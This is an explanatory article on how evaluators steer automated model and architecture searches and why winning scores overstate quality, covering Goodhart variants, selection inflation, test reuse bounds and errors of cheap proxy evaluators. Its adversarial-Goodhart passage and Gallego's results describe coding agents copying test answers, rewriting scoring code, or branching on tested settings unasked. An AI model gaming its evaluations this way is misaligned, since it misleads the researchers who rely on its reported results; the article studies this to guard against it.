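# Using a capability evaluator to guide automated architecture and model search, and whether this is benchmark gaming

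## How an evaluator guides an automated search

An automated model search is a program that designs machine-learning models by trial and error. It proposes a design, trains a model from it, scores the model, and uses the score to decide what to try next. The evaluator, which produces the score, may be a set of test questions, a measurement of how well the model predicts text, a second model that predicts the score in advance, or a language model acting as judge. The score is the search's only information about what makes a model good, so its results can be no more sound than the evaluator.

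A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its architecture is the plan for those calculations, including the number of layers and each layer's width, operation and connections to other layers. What the network learns is stored separately in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A training recipe sets how those adjustments are made, through settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. A candidate is any architecture, recipe or piece of model code that a search proposes and scores.

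A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it as a proxy for a target capability, a broader ability that nobody can measure directly, such as understanding English or writing working software.

Searching by hand is slow because researchers have to train each design to find out how good it is, and the number of possible designs grows quickly with each added choice. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, tested his own search tool on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Six ways of extracting features from the frames, five ways of reading them in sequence, four ways of pooling the result, three loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings give 108,000 possibilities, not counting settings that vary continuously. A researcher who trained one an hour, day and night, would need about twelve years to try them all.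 Li's two language-model agents completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days, using up to 16 high-end graphics processors.

### The loop

Nearly all such searches share one skeleton:

```
best, best_score = starting design, its score
history = []
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = propose(best, history)
    model     = train(candidate)      # or estimate, to save time
    score     = evaluate(model)
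    add (candidate, score) to history
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score
return best
```

Some searches keep a population of good candidates where this one keeps only the best, and some occasionally build on a poor candidate to avoid getting stuck. They all depend on the score in the same way. In Li's notation, the proposer uses the history of earlier configurations and their scores to pick a configuration c, and the system then observes only y = f(c) + ε, where f(c) is the configuration's underlying performance on the validation data and ε is random variation between training runs.

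### From fixed menus to free code

In classical neural architecture search, people define the possible design choices and an algorithm selects from them. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le established this approach in 2016 with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one neural network, the controller, to describe other networks as a sequence of choices, such as the filter size and number of filters for each layer. They then trained each described network and used its accuracy on validation data as the controller's reward.

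A search over a fixed space cannot find a design outside it, however good that design might be. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) drew architectures at random from a small fixed space as a baseline for a newer kind of search. The space allowed 3 to 8 layers, thirteen possible widths, 2 to 8 attention heads (parallel units that relate parts of the input to one another), four activation functions and two attention patterns. Because the number of heads must divide the width, the space contains about 2,500 designs.

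In most searches from 2025 and 2026, a language model reads the existing code and the results so far, then can change the code in any way rather than choosing from a fixed menu of options. The simplest well-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, only three of its files matter. One stays fixed. The agent edits the second, which holds the training code for a small language model. The human writes the third, a page of plain-English instructions. The agent makes a change, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

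Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* report, *'The Karpathy Loop'*, described a two-day run of 700 experiments that yielded 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model and found that it trained 11% faster. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counts the autoresearch result as anecdotal evidence that agents can speed up AI research.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older family of methods that includes architecture search. He answered that the older searches were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He has a point about how changes are proposed, but the evaluator's job has hardly changed since 2016. It still returns a score that determines whether a change is kept. Karpathy said that an agent swarm can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably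 efficient to evaluate", which leaves open whether the metric is worth optimizing.

Giving the search agent more freedom does not always improve the score. Wijaya adapted autoresearch to three kinds of data and ran 3,106 experiments, some with an agent free to change the architecture and some with an agent that could change only training settings such as learning rates. The score was validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on (lower is better). On English text, the free agent improved the average best score from 1.153 to 1.123, and architecture changes accounted for 81% of that gain. On molecules written as strings of characters, the restricted agent scored better.

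### Averaging over benchmarks

Bits per byte is one measurement on one kind of text. A search that aims at general ability will usually want more than that, and the obvious move is to average over many benchmarks. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, did this in Genesys, a system whose language-model agents propose new language-model architectures, review one another's proposals and write the code. Genesys looks for the design B with the highest fitness F:

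F(B) = (1 / (M × K)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Perf(B, Dᵢ, Sⱼ)

Genesys scores a design B by averaging its performance, Perf, over every combination of M benchmark tasks (Dᵢ) and K model sizes (Sⱼ). Its evaluation engine uses 29 benchmarks, and the model sizes range from 14 million to 350 million parameters.

The fitness score, F, does steer the search. Cheng and colleagues ran a version of Genesys that chose designs without any experimental results. Over the first 500 designs, the population's average fitness rose by 5.9% in the full system and by 1.7% in the version without results. Because this comparison is itself measured in fitness, it shows that the search can raise F, but not whether other measures rise too.

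F leaves out quite a lot, including speed. Genesys screens out designs that need an unreasonable amount of computation, and it stops a training run whose steps take around ten times as long as those of a reference model, but a slow design that passes these checks loses no points. F also leaves out novelty, although the purpose of the project is to find new architectures. Cheng and colleagues have the reviewing agent assess novelty because, they argue, a simple benchmark-based fitness cannot directly reflect it. They also noticed that one of their language models, GPT-4o, sometimes proposed cautious variants of known designs, which may guarantee better fitness but are less novel.

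The formula averages over K model sizes, but training every design at every size would take far too much compute, so Genesys plans for about 1,000 models at the smallest size and five at the largest. For most candidates, the average therefore mostly covers the smallest sizes. No candidate is scored at billions of parameters, the scale at which people would want to use it.

Weighting every task equally also causes problems. A design that is mediocre at everything can tie with one that is excellent at grammar and very poor at inference, and a task that small models can barely do still counts in full. Cheng and colleagues compared ten finished designs at 350 million parameters on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The scores ran from 49.8% to 53.6%, against 48.8% for their random baseline. Differences that small may be mostly noise. If the average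 includes such a task, the search will reward chance gains as much as real ones.

Other systems add more components to the score, such as a language model's assessment of each design in ASI-Arch (2025), but the search still tries to increase that score.

### The search score, the held-out score and the capability

The search score determines which candidates survive, and a search benchmark is a test that feeds into that score. A held-out test is one whose results never reach the search and which the researchers read only after the search ends. The target capability is what both tests are meant to indicate. A search can raise the search score without raising the held-out score, and it can raise both without improving the target capability much.

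Machine learning terminology makes it easy to confuse data the model has not trained on with data the search has not used. Papers commonly call validation data "held-out" because the model did not train on it, and Wijaya's does too. But Wijaya's agent kept or reverted every change according to its score on that data, so the search was optimizing for it. Wijaya's main reported figure, the best validation score in a run of about a hundred experiments, is therefore a search score.

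Li's case is more extreme. His campaign of some ten thousand experiments used a validation set of 150 clips, a tenth of the 1,500 videos in the dataset. The reuse is adaptive because each new proposal draws on how earlier ones scored on the same clips. Li notes that a proper comparison with the public competition on this dataset would need the competition's separate test set.

Karpathy's 11% gain is better evidence than a search score alone because he measured it on a larger model than the one the agent had been tuning, which shows some transfer beyond the search conditions. Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, let autoresearch run overnight on company data and got a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. Kahn gives no separate test of that gain, so it is hard to say how much of it would hold outside the search.

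Nanochat, the small language-model codebase that Karpathy cut down to make autoresearch, keeps a leaderboard with somewhat stricter rules. According to its documentation on Mintlify, an entry must beat GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark score. Entrants must also report bits per byte, since CORE can be noisy, and the change must work across model depths, not just at one size. Entrants can presumably run these checks as often as they like, so none is a held-out test in the full sense, but a trick that improves only one score at one size is less likely to pass.

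### Goodhart's law

The worry behind all this is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

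As a slogan, Goodhart's law is too blunt to be much use, since many measures stay reliable for quite a while after becoming targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. Its examples come from schools, wind measurement and colonial India, but each mechanism has a clear counterpart in model search.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If the measure is M = G + noise, where G is the real goal, a candidate with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also had good luck. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for five minutes and again for two hours, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The five-minute winner is therefore likely to be decent but rather unlikely to be the best,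 and its score will tend to overstate its quality, an effect known as selection inflation. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of inexact measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nonetheless treats it as the easiest variant to overcome, because someone who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can discount the winner's score accordingly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary designs, the ones that learn fastest in the first five minutes may well be the best after a week. But a search that optimizes hard for the five-minute score may arrive at tiny networks with very high learning rates, which learn quickly at first and then stall. Learned predictors, models that estimate a candidate's score without training it in full, can fail in the same way once the search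 moves beyond the kind of designs they learned from.

In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention raises the measure by some means other than advancing the goal. Among ordinary models, those that understand language better tend to score higher on multiple-choice benchmarks. But a search over training recipes might find that adding thousands of multiple-choice drills to the training data also raises the score. The drills make the model better at the format without necessarily improving its understanding.

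*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims, which exploits the measure knowing that someone else will select on it. A set of candidate layer widths has no aims, but a coding agent told to raise a score comes much closer to having them, and it might copy test answers into the program or rewrite the function that computes the score. Wijaya's agent could modify only the training file, which did not contain the evaluation code, so the crudest exploit, rewriting the scoring function, was unavailable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied how far an imperfect measure can be optimized, set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. That assumption is much less safe for agents that write and run their own code.

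Different variants of Goodhart's law need different remedies. Training each finalist several times with new random seeds reduces the luck behind regressional Goodhart, but it doesn't help when a training recipe scores well because it is full of multiple-choice drills.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If an evaluator's errors stay small, the search mostly wastes effort. A rare bug that gives a worthless candidate a perfect score can do real harm, because a search that tries thousands of candidates has thousands of chances to find it.

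## Why the winning score overstates the winner

Even if repeated measurements of any candidate would average out to that candidate's true quality, the winner's score will tend to be too high. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, occurs because picking the highest score favors candidates that the evaluator happened to score too high.

### Quality plus noise

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Count everything in points above or below the average candidate. A candidate has a true quality q, and its score is

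s = q + ε

where ε is noise, such as luck in which questions the test happens to contain or in the random numbers that start the training. Across candidates, q varies with standard deviation τ and ε with standard deviation σ. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. In the bell-shaped normal distribution, which the model assumes for both, about two thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation.) The squares τ² and σ² are the variances.

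Someone who sees only s wants the best guess at q. If quality and noise are independent, their variances add, so the scores have variance τ² + σ². Score and quality move together only through q, so their covariance is τ². For normal distributions, the best guess is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score:

expected q, given s = s · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is close to 1 when the candidates differ by much more than the noise, and close to 0 when they are nearly alike. The same fraction applies to the winner as to any other candidate, because once we know a candidate's score, we learn nothing more about its quality from knowing that it came first.

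Late in a search, when most candidates are variations on one good design, a plausible spread in true ability is τ = 0.5 points, and plausible test noise is σ = 1 point. A pass/fail test of 1,600 questions has about that much noise for a candidate that gets 80% right, though part of it doesn't affect the ranking, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers every candidate's score. With these figures, the fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) is 0.25 / 1.25, or one fifth. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, about 1.12 points, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner of 1,000 therefore scores about 3.6 points above the average candidate, of which about 0.7 points are true improvement and 2.9 are selection inflation.

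The same calculation for searches of other lengths, in points above the average candidate, gives:

| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Best true quality among those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 takes ten times as much work and raises the winning score by 0.7 points, but it raises the winner's actual quality by only about 0.14. The pool contains much better candidates, but their scores don't reveal which ones they are.

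The researchers would do better to spend the same budget on more accurate measurement. Suppose that instead of measuring 1,000 candidates once, they measure 250 candidates four times each, with fresh training seeds and fresh questions. Averaging the four measurements halves the noise to 0.5 points, and the fraction of the winner's measured lead that is real rises to one half. The winner scores about 2.0 points above average, which is less than the winner of the larger search scored, but its true lead of about 1.0 points is larger.

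### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst who estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed. A 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, credits Smith and Winkler with the term. Its author is a statistician who published an overlapping analysis a year after theirs.

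The simplest case in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of zero, and estimates whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, entirely because of noise. Real differences between the options reduce this expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, but more slowly than the paper first claimed. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

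Their remedy is Bayesian and amounts to the formula above. It pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates harder. If every candidate has the same noise, this doesn't change the ranking, so the top scorer is still the search's best single bet.

The winner's score is misleading when compared with the score of a design that did not go through the same selection. A standard architecture that is truly 1.5 points better than the average candidate in the example will score around 1.5 if measured once. The search's winner scores 3.6 and looks like a clear advance, though it is truly 0.8 points worse. Unequal noise causes a similar mistake inside the search. A candidate that scores 3 points on a test with σ = 1 has an expected true score of 0.6, while one that scores 2 points on a test with σ = 0.5 has an expected true score of 1.0.

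To apply the correction, researchers need values for τ and σ. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured similar quantities using 465 language models and 30 benchmarks. Its signal is how widely different models' scores spread on a benchmark, and its noise is how much a model's score varies between checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Averaging a model's score over several checkpoints made small models better predictors of how large ones would perform, as one would expect if much of the variation is due to chance.

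Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the noise model on searches where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a small selection set of tasks. In some runs they also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. With 16 items in the selection set, the best rewrite's real advantage over the others in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the noise model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064 when it assumed normally distributed effects, and 0.034 when it used the actual distribution. The normal version overestimated the share when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. These searches changed prompts rather than architectures, but the selection step is the same.

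Keeping a change only when it scores better adds to the bias if most changes are bad. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is correct on average, but the loop keeps the change only when the noise outweighs the harm. Hu and Tang calculate that in those cases the measured effect exceeds the true one by about 1.53 standard deviations, so the harmful change is logged as an average gain of about half a standard deviation. This is a realistic worry because, after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in their instrumented runs were improvements.

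### A list fixed in advance

The noise model needs estimates of τ and σ, and it assumes normal distributions. A cruder result does without them. Suppose M candidates exist before anyone draws the test, which consists of N items picked independently from the same source. Let B be the range of the score, 100 on a 100-point scale. The winner's expected inflation is then at most

B · √(ln M / 2N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof has two steps. By a standard result known as Hoeffding's lemma, the average of N independent scores in a range B strays from its true value no more readily than a normal variable with standard deviation B / (2√N). And the highest of M such errors averages at most √(2 ln M) standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives the bound. The second step holds however closely the candidates resemble one another.

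For 1,773 candidates and 10,000 items, ln M is about 7.5 and the bound is 1.9 points. With a single candidate, the bound is zero because there is no selection. A thousand times as many candidates would raise it only to 2.7 points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Cutting the test to 100 items, with the original 1,773 candidates, would raise it to 19 points.

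So a large test can be used to compare a great many models without overstating the winner by much, as long as the list of models is fixed in advance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies a stricter standard to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 validation images. It calculates that one could test 257,397 models of typical accuracy and still be 95% sure that every one of them, not just the winner on average, scored within one percentage point of its true accuracy.

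The bound covers the worst case, and actual inflation is often much smaller. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a public leaderboard with 173 models and 500 software-engineering tasks. They repeatedly ranked the models on a smaller random sample of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points. The fixed-list bound for 173 candidates and 500 items is 7.2 points. The estimate is lower partly because most of the 173 models are too weak to win by luck; Xu and colleagues place only 13 in the top group.

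Still, 0.9 points is a lot on a leaderboard. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping a benchmark private does not remove this bias, because it comes from the limited number of tasks, not from anyone having seen them. In their analysis, as in the bound, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

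The bound doesn't cover every kind of luck. It limits only how far a trained model's score can exceed that model's own true score. A search usually delivers a design for somebody else to train, and if the winning run also had a lucky training seed, the next run will lose that advantage too. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which candidate looked best on the development examples from the question of how well the whole procedure would do on average if someone ran the search again with the same budget and used its result on fresh tasks. Most readers presumably care about the second question, but the winning score does not measure that average.

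### When the search learns from its test

The searches in the previous section had no fixed list of candidates, because adaptive reuse makes the candidates depend on the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence as a source of false improvements, separate from picking the best of several candidates and from testing over many rounds. Because the dependence comes only from reuse, fresh test items in each round would remove it but leave the other two sources in place.

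The winning score can overstate accuracy much more when a search uses scores to combine candidates instead of just keeping the best one. For example, someone could write 1,000 programs that answer a test of 10,000 yes/no questions at random, each always giving the same answer to the same question. They could then submit them all, reverse the answers of those that score below 50%, and build a final program that answers each question by majority vote. Its true accuracy is 50% because its answers come from random guesses, but it will score about 60% on this test. After the reversals, the programs tend to be right very slightly more than half the time on this test, and the vote adds up those small advantages. Keeping the best of the 1,000 would have given a score of about 51.6%.

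The 1,000 submissions don't depend on one another. Only the final program uses earlier scores, but that is enough to make the inflation grow like √(k/N) for k submissions, where a fixed list allows only √(ln k / N). Mania and colleagues remark that if ordinary practice reached the faster rate, test sets everywhere would soon lose their value. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that, until the submissions become very numerous, a test with m possible answers per question takes about m times as many submissions to reach the same inflation. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gives efficient attacks that come close to the limits.

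Real searches can also overfit a tiny test. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent looked for ways to pick 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on the full set. The agent could check its methods against results from six models. Over 34 methods, the prediction error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

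### Counting what the search could have learned

One way to limit the damage is to count how much information about the test reaches the proposer. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) does this for searches that keep a candidate only if it improves the score. The search has a pool of N test instances. In each round, the proposer submits a candidate and receives one of a limited number of messages about its score. A message with two possible values carries one bit, and a message with 1,024 carries ten. Let k be the total number of bits over the search. If the proposer is told only whether each candidate was kept, k is the number of rounds.

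Now choose a small probability β of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the search has a true score more than r below its measured score, where

r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

The proof reduces the adaptive search to a fixed list by writing down, before the test is drawn, every candidate the search could reach. The first candidate depends on no feedback. After one bit there are two possible second candidates, after two bits four possible third ones, and so on. All the branches together, including the starting design, contain at most 2^(k+1) candidates. If the proposer makes random choices, those are also made beforehand. Because the list is fixed, the reasoning for fixed lists applies to every candidate on it, including those on the branch the search takes, whatever the proposer's strategy or intentions. The logarithm of 2^(k+1) is (k + 1) · ln 2,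 so the margin now grows with the square root of k instead of the square root of a logarithm.

Gallego works through an example with the dimensions of his own experiments, in which language models wrote fast programs for graphics processors. It has ten rounds, each scored on three configurations, with β set at 5%. Even if the proposer receives only one bit per round, r is about 1.33 times the range of the score. On a 100-point scale, this guarantees only that the true score is within 133 points of the measured one, which is always true. Certifying the same ten rounds to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. His actual system returned detailed speed measurements after each round, up to 1,920 bits in all, which raises the requirement to about 67,000 configurations.

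Counting one bit per round is sometimes too pessimistic. A search that rejects nearly every proposal has fewer possible histories than one that accepts half, and Sun and colleagues count the histories directly. In Karpathy's two-day run, the 20 acceptances could have fallen among the 700 rounds in about 2^128 ways, so if his agent had seen only the decisions, it would have received about 128 bits rather than 700. But an autoresearch agent also sees the scores.

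### Programs that recognize the test

Gallego shows that no proof can make the margin much smaller in general, because a proposer can be constructed that inflates its score at the same rate, √(k/N). The construction assumes that programs can recognize test instances.

The exact assumption is that some visible feature sorts the instances into m equally common groups, and that for any choice of groups there is a program that scores d points above a baseline on those groups and d points below it on the rest. The proposer pairs up the groups. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on the first group and badly on the second, and asks whether this program beats a plain one that performs equally on everything. The one-bit answer shows which of the two groups happens to have more instances in this test. After m/2 such questions, the proposer writes a final program that does well on the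 larger group in every pair and badly on the smaller one.

The two groups in a pair are equally common over all possible instances, so the gains and losses cancel and the final program is no better than the plain one. But if each group has at least four instances in this test, the final program scores higher on it by an average of at least (d/8) · √(m/N). With 48 instances in 12 groups and the largest d that the assumption allows, six yes/no answers inflate the score by an average of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The same attack gained about 14 points in Gallego's simulations.

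Whether the assumption holds depends on what the search can change. It is hard to see how a layer width in a classical architecture search could respond to one particular test question, but a program can do so with a single "if" statement. In Gallego's experiments, the programs receive each job's size and other settings when they run, and the language models that wrote them added special branches for the tested settings, though nobody had asked them to game the test.

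Gallego also proves a partial converse. If the test instances come from a very large set in which no single value is likely, programs that branch on particular values gain very little, because they would have to guess which values will appear. He compares varying the modulus of an encryption task with varying its input size. The modulus, a number that fixes the arithmetic, comes from a short public list, so a few branches cover it. The input size has some 100,000 possible values, and branching on them yields at most about an eighth as much inflation. A large set does not protect against programs that branch on ranges, such as all sizes above the median. In one simulation, branching on ranges produced more than forty times as much inflation as branching on single values.

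### The worst case and the ordinary search

A worst-case bound does not predict what a typical search does. The leaked-bits theorem covers every possible proposer, including one that uses each round to extract information about the test. Improvements may be real even when the bound guarantees nothing. The bound gave no guarantee in Gallego's experiments, but 37 of the 53 wins still carried over to a configuration that the search had not used. The lower bound has a similar limit. It shows that some proposer can reach the inflation if programs can recognize the instances, not that an agent trying to write a faster program will happen to find the same strategy.

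One reason to expect ordinary searches to stay well below the limit is that their candidates are alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Similar models have similar luck on a given test, so trying another one adds less chance of a luckier score.

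Another reason is that a search may receive thousands of bits of feedback and use very few of them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had an agent develop models on eight tasks using a validation set. They then compressed its strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had the training data but neither the first agent's code nor the validation set. The second agent largely matched the first one's results. One language-model recipe still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8. A prompt this short can hold little information about the particular validation items, and the description-length version of the theorem depends on the prompt's length rather than on everything the first agent saw.

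Bertran and colleagues also caused this failure deliberately by giving the same agents access to the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. That gap disappeared when the strategy had to be conveyed in a short prompt.

Their reassuring results also come from fairly large validation sets, with at least 5,000 items each. Li's agents ran about 10,000 experiments on 150 video clips. For a score that averages over clips, that many experiments on so few clips could inflate the winning score by up to 17.5 points, even if every candidate had been chosen before the search began.

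## How search exploits the errors of an approximate evaluator

The noise described in the previous section averages out over repeated measurements. But most architecture searches don't have enough compute to train every candidate in full even once, so they use an estimate that takes less. An estimate can be wrong about the same kind of design every time, and repeating it doesn't remove that error. A search that keeps whatever the estimate rates highest will therefore collect designs that the estimate overrates.

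An approximate evaluator saves a lot of computing time. NASBench-101 is a public table of results for 423,624 small image-recognition networks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, estimate that training them all would take roughly 25 years on Google's TPU chips.

### Four kinds of cheap estimate

The simplest estimate comes from training a small model in place of the large one. The small model may have fewer or narrower layers, or it may train on less data or for less time, as in autoresearch's five-minute runs. Each candidate still needs its own training run, which takes minutes or hours.

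Sharing weights avoids most of the work of training each candidate separately. Researchers build one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part. At each training step they pick a candidate at random and update only the parameters it uses. To score a candidate, they run its part of the supernet on validation data. But because thousands of candidates share the same parameters, none of them gets the values it would have learned if trained alone.

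A learned predictor estimates a design's accuracy from a list of its operations and connections. To build one, researchers fully train a sample of candidates, often hundreds, and fit a statistical model to the results. Training the sample takes a lot of compute, but each prediction then takes less than a second.

Training-free proxies, also called zero-cost proxies, need no trained networks. A program passes one small batch of data through an untrained network and computes a statistic. One such proxy, Jacobian covariance, takes about three seconds to compute. It measures how similarly the network responds to different images, on the theory that a network will learn poorly if its responses barely differ.

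### Rank correlation and the top of the list

A search needs the right order more than the right numbers, so researchers usually judge an estimate by its rank correlation with the results of full training. Suppose five candidates have the true order A, B, C, D, E, and two estimates order them as follows:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True order | A | B | C | D | E |
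| Estimate 1 | A | B | E | C | D |
| Estimate 2 | C | A | B | D | E |

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, counts pairs. Five candidates make ten pairs, and each estimate orders eight of them correctly and two wrongly, so τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses the distance d between each candidate's true and estimated rank:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 5, the squared distances add up to 6 for both estimates, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The two estimates score the same on both measures, but a search that keeps the top candidate gets the best design from estimate 1 and the third best from estimate 2.

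In *A Surgery of the Neural Architecture Evaluators*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a supernet on NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 designs with known accuracies. As training went from 200 to 1,000 passes through the data, Kendall's τ, which measures how often the supernet ranked pairs of designs in the right order, rose from 0.60 to 0.71. But the share of its top 5% that truly belonged there fell from 39.7% to 9.2%, when random guessing would give 5%. The supernet had become better at separating mediocre designs from bad ones, which make up most of the pairs, but much worse at identifying the best designs.

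Part of the cause was the sampling method. The 15,625 descriptions cover only 6,466 distinct networks, and simple networks have many descriptions each, so random sampling probably trained them more often. The top of the list filled with designs such as a single convolution (a filter that slides over the image). When Ning and colleagues sampled each distinct network equally, the share after 1,000 passes was 28.5%, still down from 41.5% after 200.

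They also found that, more generally, supernets tend to overrate small networks and rank large ones, which usually perform better, less accurately. Narrowing the supernet's layers did little harm to the ranking, but using fewer layers made it less reliable.

### How well the estimates rank

*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest comparison of estimates for classical architecture search, though it is now five years old. It tested 31 methods on four search spaces, using 154 combinations of setup time and time per candidate, and measured how well each method ranked 200 random architectures. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, only seven of the 31 methods were best at any combination. With enough setup time to train about 55 architectures and ten seconds per candidate, the best method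 reached a τ of 0.73, meaning it ordered about 86% of pairs correctly.

Two training-free proxies that took three seconds each outperformed every learned predictor on the two smallest spaces, even after the predictors had 30 hours of setup. But none of the six training-free proxies did well on the much larger DARTS space, which has about 10^18 architectures, so success on a small space did not reliably predict success on a large one.

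For language models, the usual cheap estimate is cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that it says rather little about reasoning. They ranked 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Loss on web text had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.36 with the models' benchmark results. (The company Liquid AI has moved its architecture search away from perplexity, a measure computed from this loss.)

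Patel and colleagues propose having each model read a worked solution to a benchmark problem instead of solving the problem. At every token, they record statistics on how well the model predicts the next token, such as whether its first guess was right and how uncertain it was. Ten such statistics, each averaged in eight ways that emphasize different tokens, give 80 metrics. They then fit a weighted sum of the metrics so that the better of two models usually gets the higher total.

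To test the method, they chose the weights using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then measured the ranking on the other two benchmarks. Over all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks, the weighted sum had a mean correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a single metric chosen the same way and 0.78 for a combination of three. The final ranking included all 18 models, so most of the models in the test had already been used to choose the weights, although the benchmarks had not.

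However, nobody had built those 18 models to score well on the metrics, so the correlation of 0.81 doesn't show how reliable the metric would be after a search had optimized it. Three other language models wrote the worked solutions, so a search over training data could probably raise the score by adding text in those models' style, even if the candidates reasoned no better.

### How the search finds the errors

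Suppose a team trains 200 random architectures and fits a predictor to the results. Each architecture has eight connections, and in most of them between one and three are skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. Within that range, each extra skip connection is associated with 0.3 points more accuracy, and the predictor learns this as a rule. The rule works well for random architectures, but the search looks for the highest prediction and so picks a network with eight skip connections. The predictor estimates that these add 2.4 points, even though the network has almost nothing to train.

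In practice, a search usually comes to exploit the predictor's errors over several rounds. In each round, some candidates rank highest because they are good and others because the predictor overrates them. The next round's candidates are variations on both, so overrated features become more common. The candidates also become less like the original 200, and the predictor has no data on such candidates to correct its errors.

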